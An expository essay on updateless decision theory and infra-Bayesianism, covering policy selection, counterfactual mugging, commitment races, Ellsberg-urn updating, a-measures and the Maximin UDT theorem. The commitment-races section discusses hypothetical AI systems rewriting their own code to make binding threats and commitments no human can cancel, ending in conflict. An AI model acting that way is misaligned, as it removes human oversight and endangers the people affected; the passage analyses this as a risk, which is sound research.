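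An agent that trusts its own calculation can't use this argument. To remain dynamically consistent, it seems to need a fixed "logical prior" that it never updates. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* reaches the uncomfortable conclusion that the agent would keep paying even when the fact looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody has a satisfactory account of such a prior. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to take theories that may be inconsistent and grade them by the share of consistency checks they pass. This gives false statements a grade between 0 and 1, but doesn't settle what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different. Soares and Fallenstein describe the difficulty as deciding which laws of logic fail under a false supposition, and how far the failure spreads.

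### Picking a policy early and carrying it out later

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, avoids reasoning from a known falsehood by having the agent choose its policy before it knows the fact. Suppose the agent has time to run a logical inductor up to stage n. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage f(n), where f is a slowly growing function such as the logarithm.
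2. It considers a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes the prices at stage n and returns an action.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest expected utility according to the early prices, except in occasional exploration rounds, when it picks a policy at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the resulting prices to the policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

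In the mugging, the early prices give an even digit a probability of about 0.5, so the policy "pay if the digit is even" scores about 4,950. By stage n the agent knows that the digit is 8, so it must pay under the policy. It doesn't use this knowledge to reconsider the policy. The early prices don't have to be 0.5, as long as they put the chance of an odd digit above the threshold of 1 in 101.

The agent pays only if the digit is too hard to calculate by stage f(n). Suppose n is 1,000,000 and the inductor learns the digit at stage 500. If f is the logarithm to base 2, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 20 and pays. If f is the square root, it chooses at stage 1,000, when it already knows the digit, and refuses.

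The same method handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An agent that first works out what the predictor did will see no reason to leave the transparent box, and even a weak predictor can learn to expect this. Under policy selection, the agent chooses its policy in a short early stage that the predictor can reproduce. The agent therefore chooses one-boxing at that stage, and the predictor fills the opaque box. In evidential blackmail, the agent chooses at the early stage to refuse because paying doesn't change the chance of a scandal.

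In another case, a creator builds an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent finds planting a nuisance but prefers it to never existing. The early stage favours planting only if it hasn't yet worked out that the agent exists. If the agent starts with axioms about itself, or with sensory data, it may know this too soon.

Exploration rounds keep the agent from holding on to false beliefs about options it never tries, but they cause trouble in a problem called Troll Bridge. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing is worth 10, but if the agent crosses because of an exploration round, a troll destroys the bridge and crossing is worth 0. Suppose the early stage had a proof that crossing is worth 0. The agent would then cross only when exploring, the troll would destroy the bridge, and crossing would be worth 0. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a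 reasoner that can prove this conditional can also prove the statement. The agent therefore comes to believe that crossing is worth 0 and stays put, for any f that keeps growing. Demski presented this as a sketch that he hadn't checked in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted in a comment that the proof works.

Demski himself calls policy selection "a dirty trick". It needs an early stage with beliefs good enough to evaluate policies but without the knowledge the agent should ignore, and the theory doesn't specify which stage that is. With a slower f, the agent pays Omega on easier digits but also chooses its policies using cruder beliefs.

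### The cost of letting actions depend on a fact

Richard Ngo suggested in a comment adding another level, in which a still earlier stage decides how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that Demski's problem would remain. More levels give more protection against learning too much, but they leave the first decision to a stage that knows even less. In Soto's view, no stopping point can remove both problems, because the "chaos" of an early stage is a lack of updating and the dangerous knowledge of a later stage is an excess of it.

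The trade-off applies to each fact separately. If an agent lets its action depend on a fact, it can fit the action to the world it is in. But the agent it would have been had the fact been otherwise may then act differently, and the two can no longer count on each other. Suppose an agent might meet Omega, or might enter a quiz that pays $1,000 for the correct parity of the digit. Before it knows the digit, it can expect the following from each policy:

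| Policy | Quiz | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Use the digit in both cases | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ignore the digit in both cases | 500 | 4,950 |
| Use the digit only in the quiz | 1,000 | 4,950 |

One reply, which the last row supports, is that the agent can learn the digit and still act as if it hadn't when it meets Omega. Defenders of updateless decision theory often say that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted.

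That works here because the agent foresaw both situations and could settle in advance where to use the digit. A real agent can't list every situation in which a fact might matter. If it waits until it knows the fact before deciding whether to use it, the decision may depend on the fact. An agent that knows the digit is even can see that using this knowledge saves it $100, so its decision no longer takes the odd branch into account. If the decision doesn't depend on the fact, the agent is still updateless about it and is bound by whatever its earlier self chose. Soto makes the same point about policy selection in a comment. To know exactly which information to use, an agent must either have thought hard about the matter already, and so have updated, or have started with the right prior by luck.

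This argument shows that no rule works for every prior, but some rule may still work well for the priors and problems that agents actually have. Soto thinks researchers should study those instead of seeking a general theorem. Demski, replying to Ngo, also wanted to follow human intuitions about which facts to ignore. He warned that an AI system might hand control to beings we don't think exist if it ignored too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignored too little.

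### Revising the prior

Demski developed that worry in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, or the same digit of pi. If the result had been different, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. An updateless agent that values each dollar equally keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch it has known all along to be unreal, and many people who would pay once will balk at this.

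The prior may also contain worlds that are merely strange. In Demski's example, an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that it will live on Earth or in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of updating everywhere else. If the lizards' reward is worth more than the 4,950 at stake with Omega, the agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even after learning that it lives there. With a one-in-a-million chance of Lizard World, a reward of about 5 billion would have the same effect. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but such a prior is likely to contain many worlds like Lizard World.

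Demski considers a condition he calls eventual learning. At each time, the agent chooses the policy with the best ex ante score, computed from beliefs that include its observations up to some earlier time. That earlier time keeps advancing. The agent can therefore pay Omega for a recent toss but eventually stops paying for an old one. This resembles policy selection, with a delay in place of the early stage, and it also leaves the length of the delay open. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning.

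A defender of strict updatelessness can object that an agent that ignores another branch gives up something valuable according to its own prior, and so has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski answers that nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged, and that an agent with a crude prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance. He also imagines people building an AI system to act on the human prior when they can't tell which of two candidates is the right one. They would want the system to find out rather than weigh both equally forever.

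Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, had proposed a more specific reason for revising a prior. An agent may fail to think of a possibility at all, which is different from giving it a low probability. They illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" by driving straight on. Alice faces a predictor who normally works out her policy and responds in its own best interest. Unknown to her, there are also "crazy" predictors who always dare. Her payoffs depend on what she would do on seeing the predictor dare:

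| Alice's response to a dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 (the predictor swerves) | −10 (they crash) |
| Swerve | −1 (the predictor dares) | −1 (the predictor dares) |

Alice at first considers only normal predictors, so she adopts a policy of daring. Then she sees the predictor dare and realises that it might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its policy and crashes. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of crazy predictors, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice settles on a prior of 1/2 that the predictor is crazy, daring scores −5 and swerving scores −1, so she swerves.

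She still doesn't update on the predictor's dare. If she decides that the prior chance of a crazy predictor should have been 5%, daring scores −0.5 and remains the better policy. She then drives on and crashes, even though the dare shows that she faces a crazy predictor, since a normal one would have swerved against her policy.

Open-mindedness also lets others exploit Alice. If a normal predictor foresees that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will dare for that reason, and she will lose 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior, and they prefer that it follow the best policy. In a reply to a comment, they add that an agent that drops a commitment in this way loses no expected value, as measured by the prior it now thinks it should have had. They would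 also let an agent revise its prior after reflecting on the principles for setting one, but it would still have to find good principles.

Demski's latest proposal, *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), changes how the agent combines its hypotheses. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and calculates how well it would do under each if it simply updated. It then picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains over that fallback. Suppose one policy gains 1,000,000 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, while a second policy gains 10 under each. The first policy has the larger sum, but the agent picks the second because its product is 100 rather than 0. Enormous stakes under one hypothesis therefore can't justify a policy that gains nothing under the others, as they could in Lizard World under an ordinary average.

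The result depends heavily on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If an odd and an even digit count as separate hypotheses, the even one only loses by paying Omega, so it has no reason to agree. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, both would agree to always paying, because it gains $9,900 on each branch. If a single hypothesis covers both digits, it can average over them and favour paying Omega. The division of the prior therefore settles some of what the choice of stopping point settled before. The defence given in discussion of the proposal rests on uncertainty about values. An agent that cares half about rainbows and half about puppies should maximise the total, even if that means making only rainbows, but an agent that cares about one of them and doesn't know which has more reason to compromise.

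### Committing before thinking

Another agent's decision is also the result of a computation, so an agent can sometimes learn it just by thinking, though in a conflict it may regret doing so. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences give in to threats they believe, and make threats when they expect others to give in. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver is then better off swerving. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. The order that matters is the order in which the agents learn about each other, which can differ from chronological order.

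Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. An agent might do this early, to avoid learning that its rival has already committed, and so fix its policy while it knows very little. In a game of Chicken, the drivers crash if both throw out their steering wheels without knowing what the other is doing.

An agent can discourage such tactics without always daring. Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs and each loses 0.5 if both swerve. If Alice answers a dare by daring back one time in ten, a predictor that dares loses 1 on average, so it would do better to settle for both swerving. This defence requires both sides to agree on what counts as aggression. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses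 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Each system makes a demand that is fair by its own standard but bullying by the other's, and they end up at war.

Kokotajlo argues that foreseeing this problem may not help even a system clever enough to be dangerous, because all the agents would gain if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner. He answers the objection that serious threats are fairly rare among people by arguing that a program could alter its own code to bind itself far more firmly than a person can. He is not certain that the problem is large.

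*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses the same danger from tools that let AI agents make binding promises. Such tools could help agents cooperate when they don't trust one another, but they could also make threats credible. A commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents. Rivals who do this may bind themselves to incompatible demands.

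## Worst-case evaluation and the infra-Bayesian update

An agent that fixes its policy early has to rely on the prior it holds at the time, and that prior may leave out the truth. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who have been publishing on infra-Bayesianism since 2020, designed the theory for agents in this position. It replaces the single prior with a set of probability distributions and scores each policy under the distribution in the set that is worst for it. Under this scoring, what an agent would do on branches it never reaches can change what it should do now, even when nobody is predicting its behaviour.

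### Agents with no correct hypothesis

A Bayesian agent assigns prior probabilities to a list of hypotheses, each of which fully describes how the environment behaves. If the true description has any positive probability, the prior contains a "grain of truth". A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then guarantees that the agent's predictions will converge on the truth about what happens under the policy it follows, though the agent may stay wrong forever about what would have happened under a different policy. Without a grain of truth, the guarantee does not hold.

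*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening part of Brittany Gelb's introduction *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, illustrates the problem with a coin. The agent assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After seeing k heads in n flips, it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, this estimate settles at 1/2. The agent misses the pattern, but no other bias would describe the coin better.

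Now suppose that each run is twice as long as the one before: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are tails. After fifteen flips it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 0.65, but the next sixteen flips are heads. The estimate never converges, and each stretch of bad predictions is longer than the one before.

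A longer list of hypotheses would fix this example but not the general problem. An agent can't use a hypothesis that takes more computing power than the agent has. The real world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents that are more complex, so the agent can't compute an exact description of the world. Kosoy told Filan (2021) that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give this belief a probability of one because every hypothesis on their list is simple enough for them to compute.

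A comment on Gelb's post questions whether an agent needs to compute a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose one of two rules assigns a number to each graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines). The first rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large graphs. But a learner that can choose the graph needs only one label to tell the rules apart. If it joins every point to every other, the label is the total number of points under the first rule and 1 under the second. A reply accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, arguing that in practice nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn and that also included an exact description of the universe.

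An infra-Bayesian agent works with partial hypotheses instead. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel (writing as Diffractor) gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may follow a rule too complex for the agent to compute. The agent represents the hypothesis by the set of all distributions in which every other bit is 0, and it assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. The hypothesis can be true even if the agent could never have written down the distribution that generates the sequence.

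### Scoring by the worst distribution

If C is the agent's set of distributions, the score of a policy π is

worst-case score of π = min over P in C of Σ P(h | π) · u(h)

The agent picks the policy with the highest such score. Diffractor imagines a being called Murphy who sees the policy and then picks the worst environment in the set. If the true distribution is in C, the agent can expect at least this score, and usually more, since real environments are rarely so hostile.

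Gelb uses a betting game to show how this differs from Bayesian reasoning. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega asks Bob one of the questions. Bob can refuse to bet, or he can answer and win $1.10 if he is right or lose $1 if he is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his reply doesn't affect the truth or which question Omega asks. Whatever distribution he holds, he must then give either "yes" or "no" at least a 50% chance of being right, so he always expects to gain at least 5 cents on average by betting.

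But Omega knows the true answers and how Bob would reply to each question. Whenever Bob would get a question wrong, Omega asks him one that he would get wrong. He would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = $0.475 per round. An infra-Bayesian called Ingrid instead considers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever bets she plans, her set of distributions includes one under which she loses an average of $0.475 per round. She therefore refuses to bet, which guarantees her $0.

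The agent's caution depends on how large the set is. If C contained every possible distribution, no bet that could lose would look worth taking. The agent can therefore combine sets using ordinary probabilities. If it gives one partial hypothesis a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, it works out the worst case under each and averages the two results with those weights, so it is pessimistic only about what each hypothesis leaves open.

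Economists call the basic rule maxmin expected utility and use it to model the choices people make in a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized the rule in 1989.

### The urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1/3. If the probability of drawing a black ball is b, then the probability of drawing a yellow ball is 2/3 − b, where b can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

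Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives $1 and the game ends. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and receives $1 if the bet is correct.

A policy of betting on black pays out on black or yellow, so its expected payoff is b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, whatever b is. A policy of betting on red pays out on red or yellow, so its expected payoff is 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b. In the worst case, b is 2/3, there are no yellow balls, and the expected payoff of betting on red is 1/3. Before the draw, the agent should therefore plan to bet on black.

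Now suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule. The probabilities become

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b)

P(black | not yellow) = b / (1/3 + b)

The lowest probability of red is 1/3, when b is 2/3, and the lowest probability of black is 0, when b is 0. Betting on red now guarantees 1/3 and betting on black guarantees nothing, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

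To see what the yellow branch has to do with this, we can change the payment for a yellow ball from $1 to nothing:

| Payment on yellow | Worst-case score of betting on red | Worst-case score of betting on black |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two games are identical, yet the best policy bets on black in one and on red in the other. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a version of this urn to show that an agent that looks only at the rest of the tree can't follow the best policy in both games, because it has to treat identical situations alike.

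Nobody in this game predicts the agent or reacts to its policy. For any single value of b, the score still splits into a part for yellow and a part for everything else, as it did in the separable case with one prior. But the agent takes the minimum of the sum over b, and both parts depend on b. When b is low, a bet on black seldom wins but yellow balls are common, so the payment on yellow compensates for the bet on black. It does not protect a bet on red when b is high.

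Information can harm an agent that updates each distribution separately. Before the draw, it can foresee that it will switch to red if it hears "not yellow", which leaves it with a guarantee of 1/3. If it could bet without hearing anything, it would choose black and guarantee itself 2/3. Judged by its worst-case score, it should pay up to 33 cents to avoid hearing the information.

Other familiar ways of updating do no better. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the highest probability to what it observed. After "not yellow" it keeps only b = 2/3, so it thinks black is twice as likely as red. It therefore bets correctly when yellow pays $1 but incorrectly when yellow pays nothing.

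### Storing the value of an excluded branch

Kosoy and Appel solve the problem by attaching more information to each distribution. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, c), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and c is a constant. (The usual letter for the constant is b, which the urn already uses.) If f gives the utility of each history, the a-measure values it at

λ · E_μ[f] + c

At the start, every distribution has a λ of 1 and a c of 0. When the agent makes an observation L, it updates each a-measure in the way that *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* sets out for the finite case:

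1. It deletes the histories that L rules out, without scaling up the probabilities of the others.
2. It works out the expected utility that those deleted histories contributed, given what its policy prescribes there, and adds this to c.

In the urn, an observation of "not yellow" leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and b on black. The yellow branch paid $1 with probability 2/3 − b, so that amount goes into the constant. For three possible values of b, the result is as follows:

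| b | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant c | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Betting on black is worth 2/3 in every row, and the worst value for red is 1/3. These match the scores before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. If yellow pays nothing, all the constants are 0. Black is then worth 0 in the worst case and red is worth 1/3, so the agent bets on red, as it planned for that game.

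The agent needs the unscaled weights as well as the constant. The weights add up to 1/3 when b is 0 and to 1 when b is 2/3, and these totals show how strongly each distribution predicted the observation. Updating each distribution separately scales both totals to 1 and loses this information.

After the update, the agent rescales its values so that they behave like expectations again. Let V(f) be the worst value of f over all the updated a-measures, and write V(0) and V(1) for the worst values when every remaining history is worth 0 or 1. The rescaled value is

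[V(f) − V(0)] / [V(1) − V(0)]

In the urn with a $1 payment on yellow, V(0) is 0 and V(1) is 1, so rescaling changes nothing. If the agent had known from the start that b was between 1/6 and 1/2, black would be worth 2/3, red would be worth 1/2, V(0) would be 1/6 and V(1) would be 1. The rescaled values would then be 3/5 for black and 2/5 for red. Rescaling never changes which option is better, because it subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number. If V(1) equals V(0), the division is impossible, much as a Bayesian can't condition on an event of probability zero.

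With just one distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. In that case

V(f) = P(L) · E[f | L] + c

so V(0) is c, V(1) is P(L) + c, and the rescaled value is E[f | L]. The constant cancels, just as the value of the other branches did in the separable case. With several distributions, each has its own constant, and no single subtraction removes them all.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the update is dynamically consistent. If two policies differ only in what they prescribe after some history, the agent ranks them the same way before and after reaching that history. This is because, before rescaling, the updated value of a continuation under each distribution is the expected utility on the branch the agent has reached plus the stored expected utility of the other branches. That sum is the whole policy's expected utility under the distribution, so its minimum over the set is the policy's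 worst-case score from the start. The argument assumes that changing the continuation doesn't affect the other branches, so predictors require a further device.

### What the agent has to know about the other branches

To calculate the constant, an agent needs to know its utility on each excluded branch, and therefore what it would have done there. This requirement is easy to miss in the urn example because the agent has no choice to make after a yellow ball is drawn. Diffractor gives an example where the agent's choice on an excluded branch matters.

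An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The four policies score as follows:

| Says after tails | Says after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
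|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so the observation favours neither. Each reply now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that considers only future rewards has no reason to prefer either reply. An agent that would have said "tails" after tails stores a constant of 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Because its constant for COPY is higher, it says "tails", which earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. If it would have said "heads" after tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25, and it should say "heads" now.

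An agent that is wrong about its own behaviour can therefore choose badly. If it wrongly believes that it would have said "tails" after tails, it says "tails" after heads and follows the only policy that guarantees nothing. Kosoy and Appel treat full knowledge of the policy on excluded branches as a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet. To meet it over a long history, an agent would need to know what it would have done on every path it did not take, and how much utility it could expect there under each distribution.

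In return, the agent, unlike an updateless one, doesn't have to keep every excluded history. It can store the value of those histories as a single number for each distribution and then delete them, because its later choices depend on them only through those numbers.

Critics of paying Omega can object to the constant that an agent that knows the ball isn't yellow also knows it won't receive the payment for yellow, so insurance against a shortage of yellow balls is no use to it. In counterfactual mugging, however, paying Omega is a certain loss after tails, whereas here the agent doesn't know which bet is better for it, and black may well be the more likely colour after "not yellow". The case for black is also stronger if the agent plays many times with the same urn and the ball goes back after each draw. Always betting on black then earns an average of about 67 cents a game whatever b is,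 while always betting on red may earn only 33 cents. The agent does collect the payments on yellow in the games where yellow is drawn. For a single draw, someone who cares only about the branch they are on can still reject the constant, and dynamic consistency alone won't persuade them.

### Rectangular sets

Economists had already proposed ways to reconcile worst-case scoring with dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep the rule that an agent ignores excluded branches and updates each distribution separately. They prove that a worst-case agent following this rule is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of distributions is "rectangular".

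To build a rectangular set, the agent assigns a range of probabilities to what it might learn next after each history it could reach, then includes every combination of values from those ranges. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so can the probability of red given "not yellow". In the original set, the product of these two probabilities is always 1/3, the known share of red balls. The rectangular set doesn't require this, so it includes a distribution in which both probabilities are 1 and every ball is red.

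With this larger set, betting on black guarantees nothing, because all the balls might be red. Betting on red still guarantees 1/3. The agent now prefers red both before and after it hears "not yellow", so it is consistent, but only because it scores policies as if it didn't know how many balls were red. Epstein and Schneider work through a narrower case, with b between 1/6 and 1/2. Betting on black originally guarantees 2/3 and betting on red guarantees 1/2. Under the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, black's guarantee falls to 4/9 and red's stays at 1/2. They acknowledge that this reverses an intuitive preference and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings with Knightian uncertainty.

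They find it much more natural when an agent forms its beliefs one step at a time. Their example is a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. Whatever has happened so far, the agent thinks the probability of a rise is within a fixed range, for example between 0.4 and 0.6. The true probability can differ at every step, so the worst case on one branch doesn't constrain the worst case on another. The score can then be split by branch again, and the agent can safely plan by working backwards from the end.

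Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, the original urn set is already rectangular, since red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and the share of black among the rest can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that relies on rectangularity must therefore know in advance what it will learn and when. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds a similar condition for a different model of choice under ambiguity.

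### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of distributions and change the update rule. Their agent chooses a plan using the whole set. After an observation, it applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected so that the agent still ranks the plan best.

In the urn with a $1 payment on yellow, the plan is to bet on black. The agent can keep the distributions in which black is at least as likely as red (b ≥ 1/3). After "not yellow", a bet on black then guarantees 1/2 and a bet on red guarantees 1/3, so the agent bets on black. If yellow pays nothing, the plan is to bet on red. The agent keeps the distributions with b ≤ 1/3, and a bet on red guarantees 1/2 while a bet on black guarantees 0.

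Hanany and Klibanoff add another option to show that the agent can't use b = 1/3 in both games, even though that value makes the two bets equally good. For this urn, the new option could pay 60 cents if the ball is red or black. The best plans stay the same, because the new option guarantees only 0.6 when yellow pays $1 and 0.2 when it pays nothing. But after "not yellow", the agent must now give black a probability of at least 0.6 to stick to black in the first case, and red at least 0.6 to stick to red in the second, so no single distribution works for both.

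The agent's beliefs after an observation thus depend on what it planned and which options it had. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that rules of this kind must depend to some extent on the options, even if the agent remembers its plan. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) later gave algorithms for such updates. When the set of distributions is already rectangular, the most cautious of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keep every distribution and agree with Epstein and Schneider's.

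For the urn with a $1 payment on yellow, the four methods give these guarantees:

| Method | Red, before | Black, before | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update each distribution separately | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rectangular set | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Plan-dependent update | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

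Hanany and Klibanoff's update rule guarantees less than Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian update. Their rule ensures that the chosen plan is still best after an observation, but the agent may change its ranking of the options it rejected. Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that no rule of their type can preserve the whole ranking. The infra-Bayesian update does preserve it. This is consistent with their proof, which covers only agents that end up with a set of ordinary probability distributions, because the infra-Bayesian update uses a-measures, which also have scale factors and constants.

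The infra-Bayesian update ranks options by a rule that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler had already proposed in economics in 1992. The rule says that, after an event, an agent should rank its options as it would have at the start, holding fixed its original plan for the case where the event didn't happen. A-measures let an agent with worst-case scoring follow this rule without recalculating everything from the start. Hill (2020) argues instead that economists have formalised dynamic consistency incorrectly, and that a better definition removes its conflict with preferences like Ellsberg's.

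Preserving the ranking makes the agent's later preferences unusual. Suppose the ball isn't yellow, yellow would have paid $1, and someone offers the agent an extra $1 whichever colour it bets on and whether or not it wins. Under ordinary worst-case scoring, a sure bonus raises both options equally, so it can't change the choice. For the infra-Bayesian agent, the bonus is worth 1/3 + b, the total weight left on red and black. Red is now worth 4/3 whatever b is, while black is worth 1 + b, which could be as little as 1, so the agent switches from black to red. It would have made the same choice before the draw if it had known about the bonus. Losing the bet would then pay $1, the same as yellow, so the payment on yellow would no longer make up for a shortage of black balls.

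## Predicted policies in infra-Bayesianism and what an agent can learn about them

The infra-Bayesian update keeps an agent dynamically consistent as long as its instructions for one branch don't affect what happens on another. When there is a predictor, they do affect it, so Kosoy and Appel replace the single environment that depends on the agent's policy with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the predictor might expect.

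### One environment for each prediction

An agent often can't work out what Omega has predicted. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob. The agent therefore has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction. In each environment in the agent's set, Omega has already predicted one policy and acts on that prediction, whatever the agent's real policy is.

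This isn't enough on its own. In Newcomb's problem, Murphy (the imaginary being who picks the worst environment in the set) would always choose an environment where the opaque box is empty, so two-boxing would guarantee $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule that if the agent ever acts against the policy the environment assumes, the history ends and the agent receives unlimited reward. They call this outcome Nirvana.

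| Agent's policy | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | unlimited | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box | unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Murphy chooses the worst environment for the agent, and so avoids any that gives it a chance of Nirvana's unlimited reward. That leaves only the environment in which the prediction is correct, and the agent one-boxes because 1,000,000 is more than 1,000. This works only if every policy leaves Murphy at least one environment with no chance of Nirvana. Otherwise the agent would neglect everything else to pursue a reward it never receives.

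In Newcomb's problem, the agent behaves just like an evidential agent that gives no credence to mistaken predictions. The two behave differently in counterfactual mugging, where the evidential agent refuses to pay.

### Counterfactual mugging after tails

Kosoy and Appel's theory needs utilities with a lower limit, so it helps to add 100 to every payoff in the mugging. This doesn't change how policies compare. After tails, the agent now gets 0 if it pays and 100 if it refuses. After heads, it gets 10,100 if Omega predicted that it would pay and 100 otherwise.

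The agent's set contains two environments. In one, Omega expects payment, so the heads branch contributes 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050 to the expected utility. In the other, Omega expects refusal, so that branch contributes 0.5 × 100 = 50. When the coin lands tails, these amounts become the constants, and tails keeps its weight of 1/2.

| Omega expects | Weight on tails | Constant | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
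|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1/2 | 5,050 | 5,050 | unlimited |
| Refusal | 1/2 | 50 | unlimited | 100 |

In the worst case, paying is worth 5,050 and refusing is worth 100, so the agent pays. Both figures are 100 higher than the scores from before the toss.

The agent needs both the constants and Nirvana to reach this result. Without the constants, paying would be worth 0 in the worst case and refusing 50. With the constants but without Nirvana, Murphy could have Omega expect a refusal from everyone, so paying would be worth 50 and refusing 100. The agent would refuse in both cases.

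### The Maximin UDT theorem

Kosoy and Appel prove a general result that they call Maximin UDT. Let E be a set of environments, each of which may depend on the agent's policy. If E meets a continuity condition, they can translate it into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis under which the best policies are

argmax over π of min over e in E of E[u | π, e]

Here E[u | π, e] is the expected utility of following π in environment e. If the set contains a single environment, the minimisation has no effect, and the agent chooses the same policy as it would under updateless decision theory.

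The two theories can differ when there are several possible environments. Suppose an agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether it faces Omega or No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused to pay Omega. An agent that pays Omega gets nothing from No-mega, and one that refuses gets nothing from Omega, so both policies guarantee only 0 and the worst-case rule doesn't favour either. An updateless agent with a single prior would pay as long as it thought No-mega unlikely enough.

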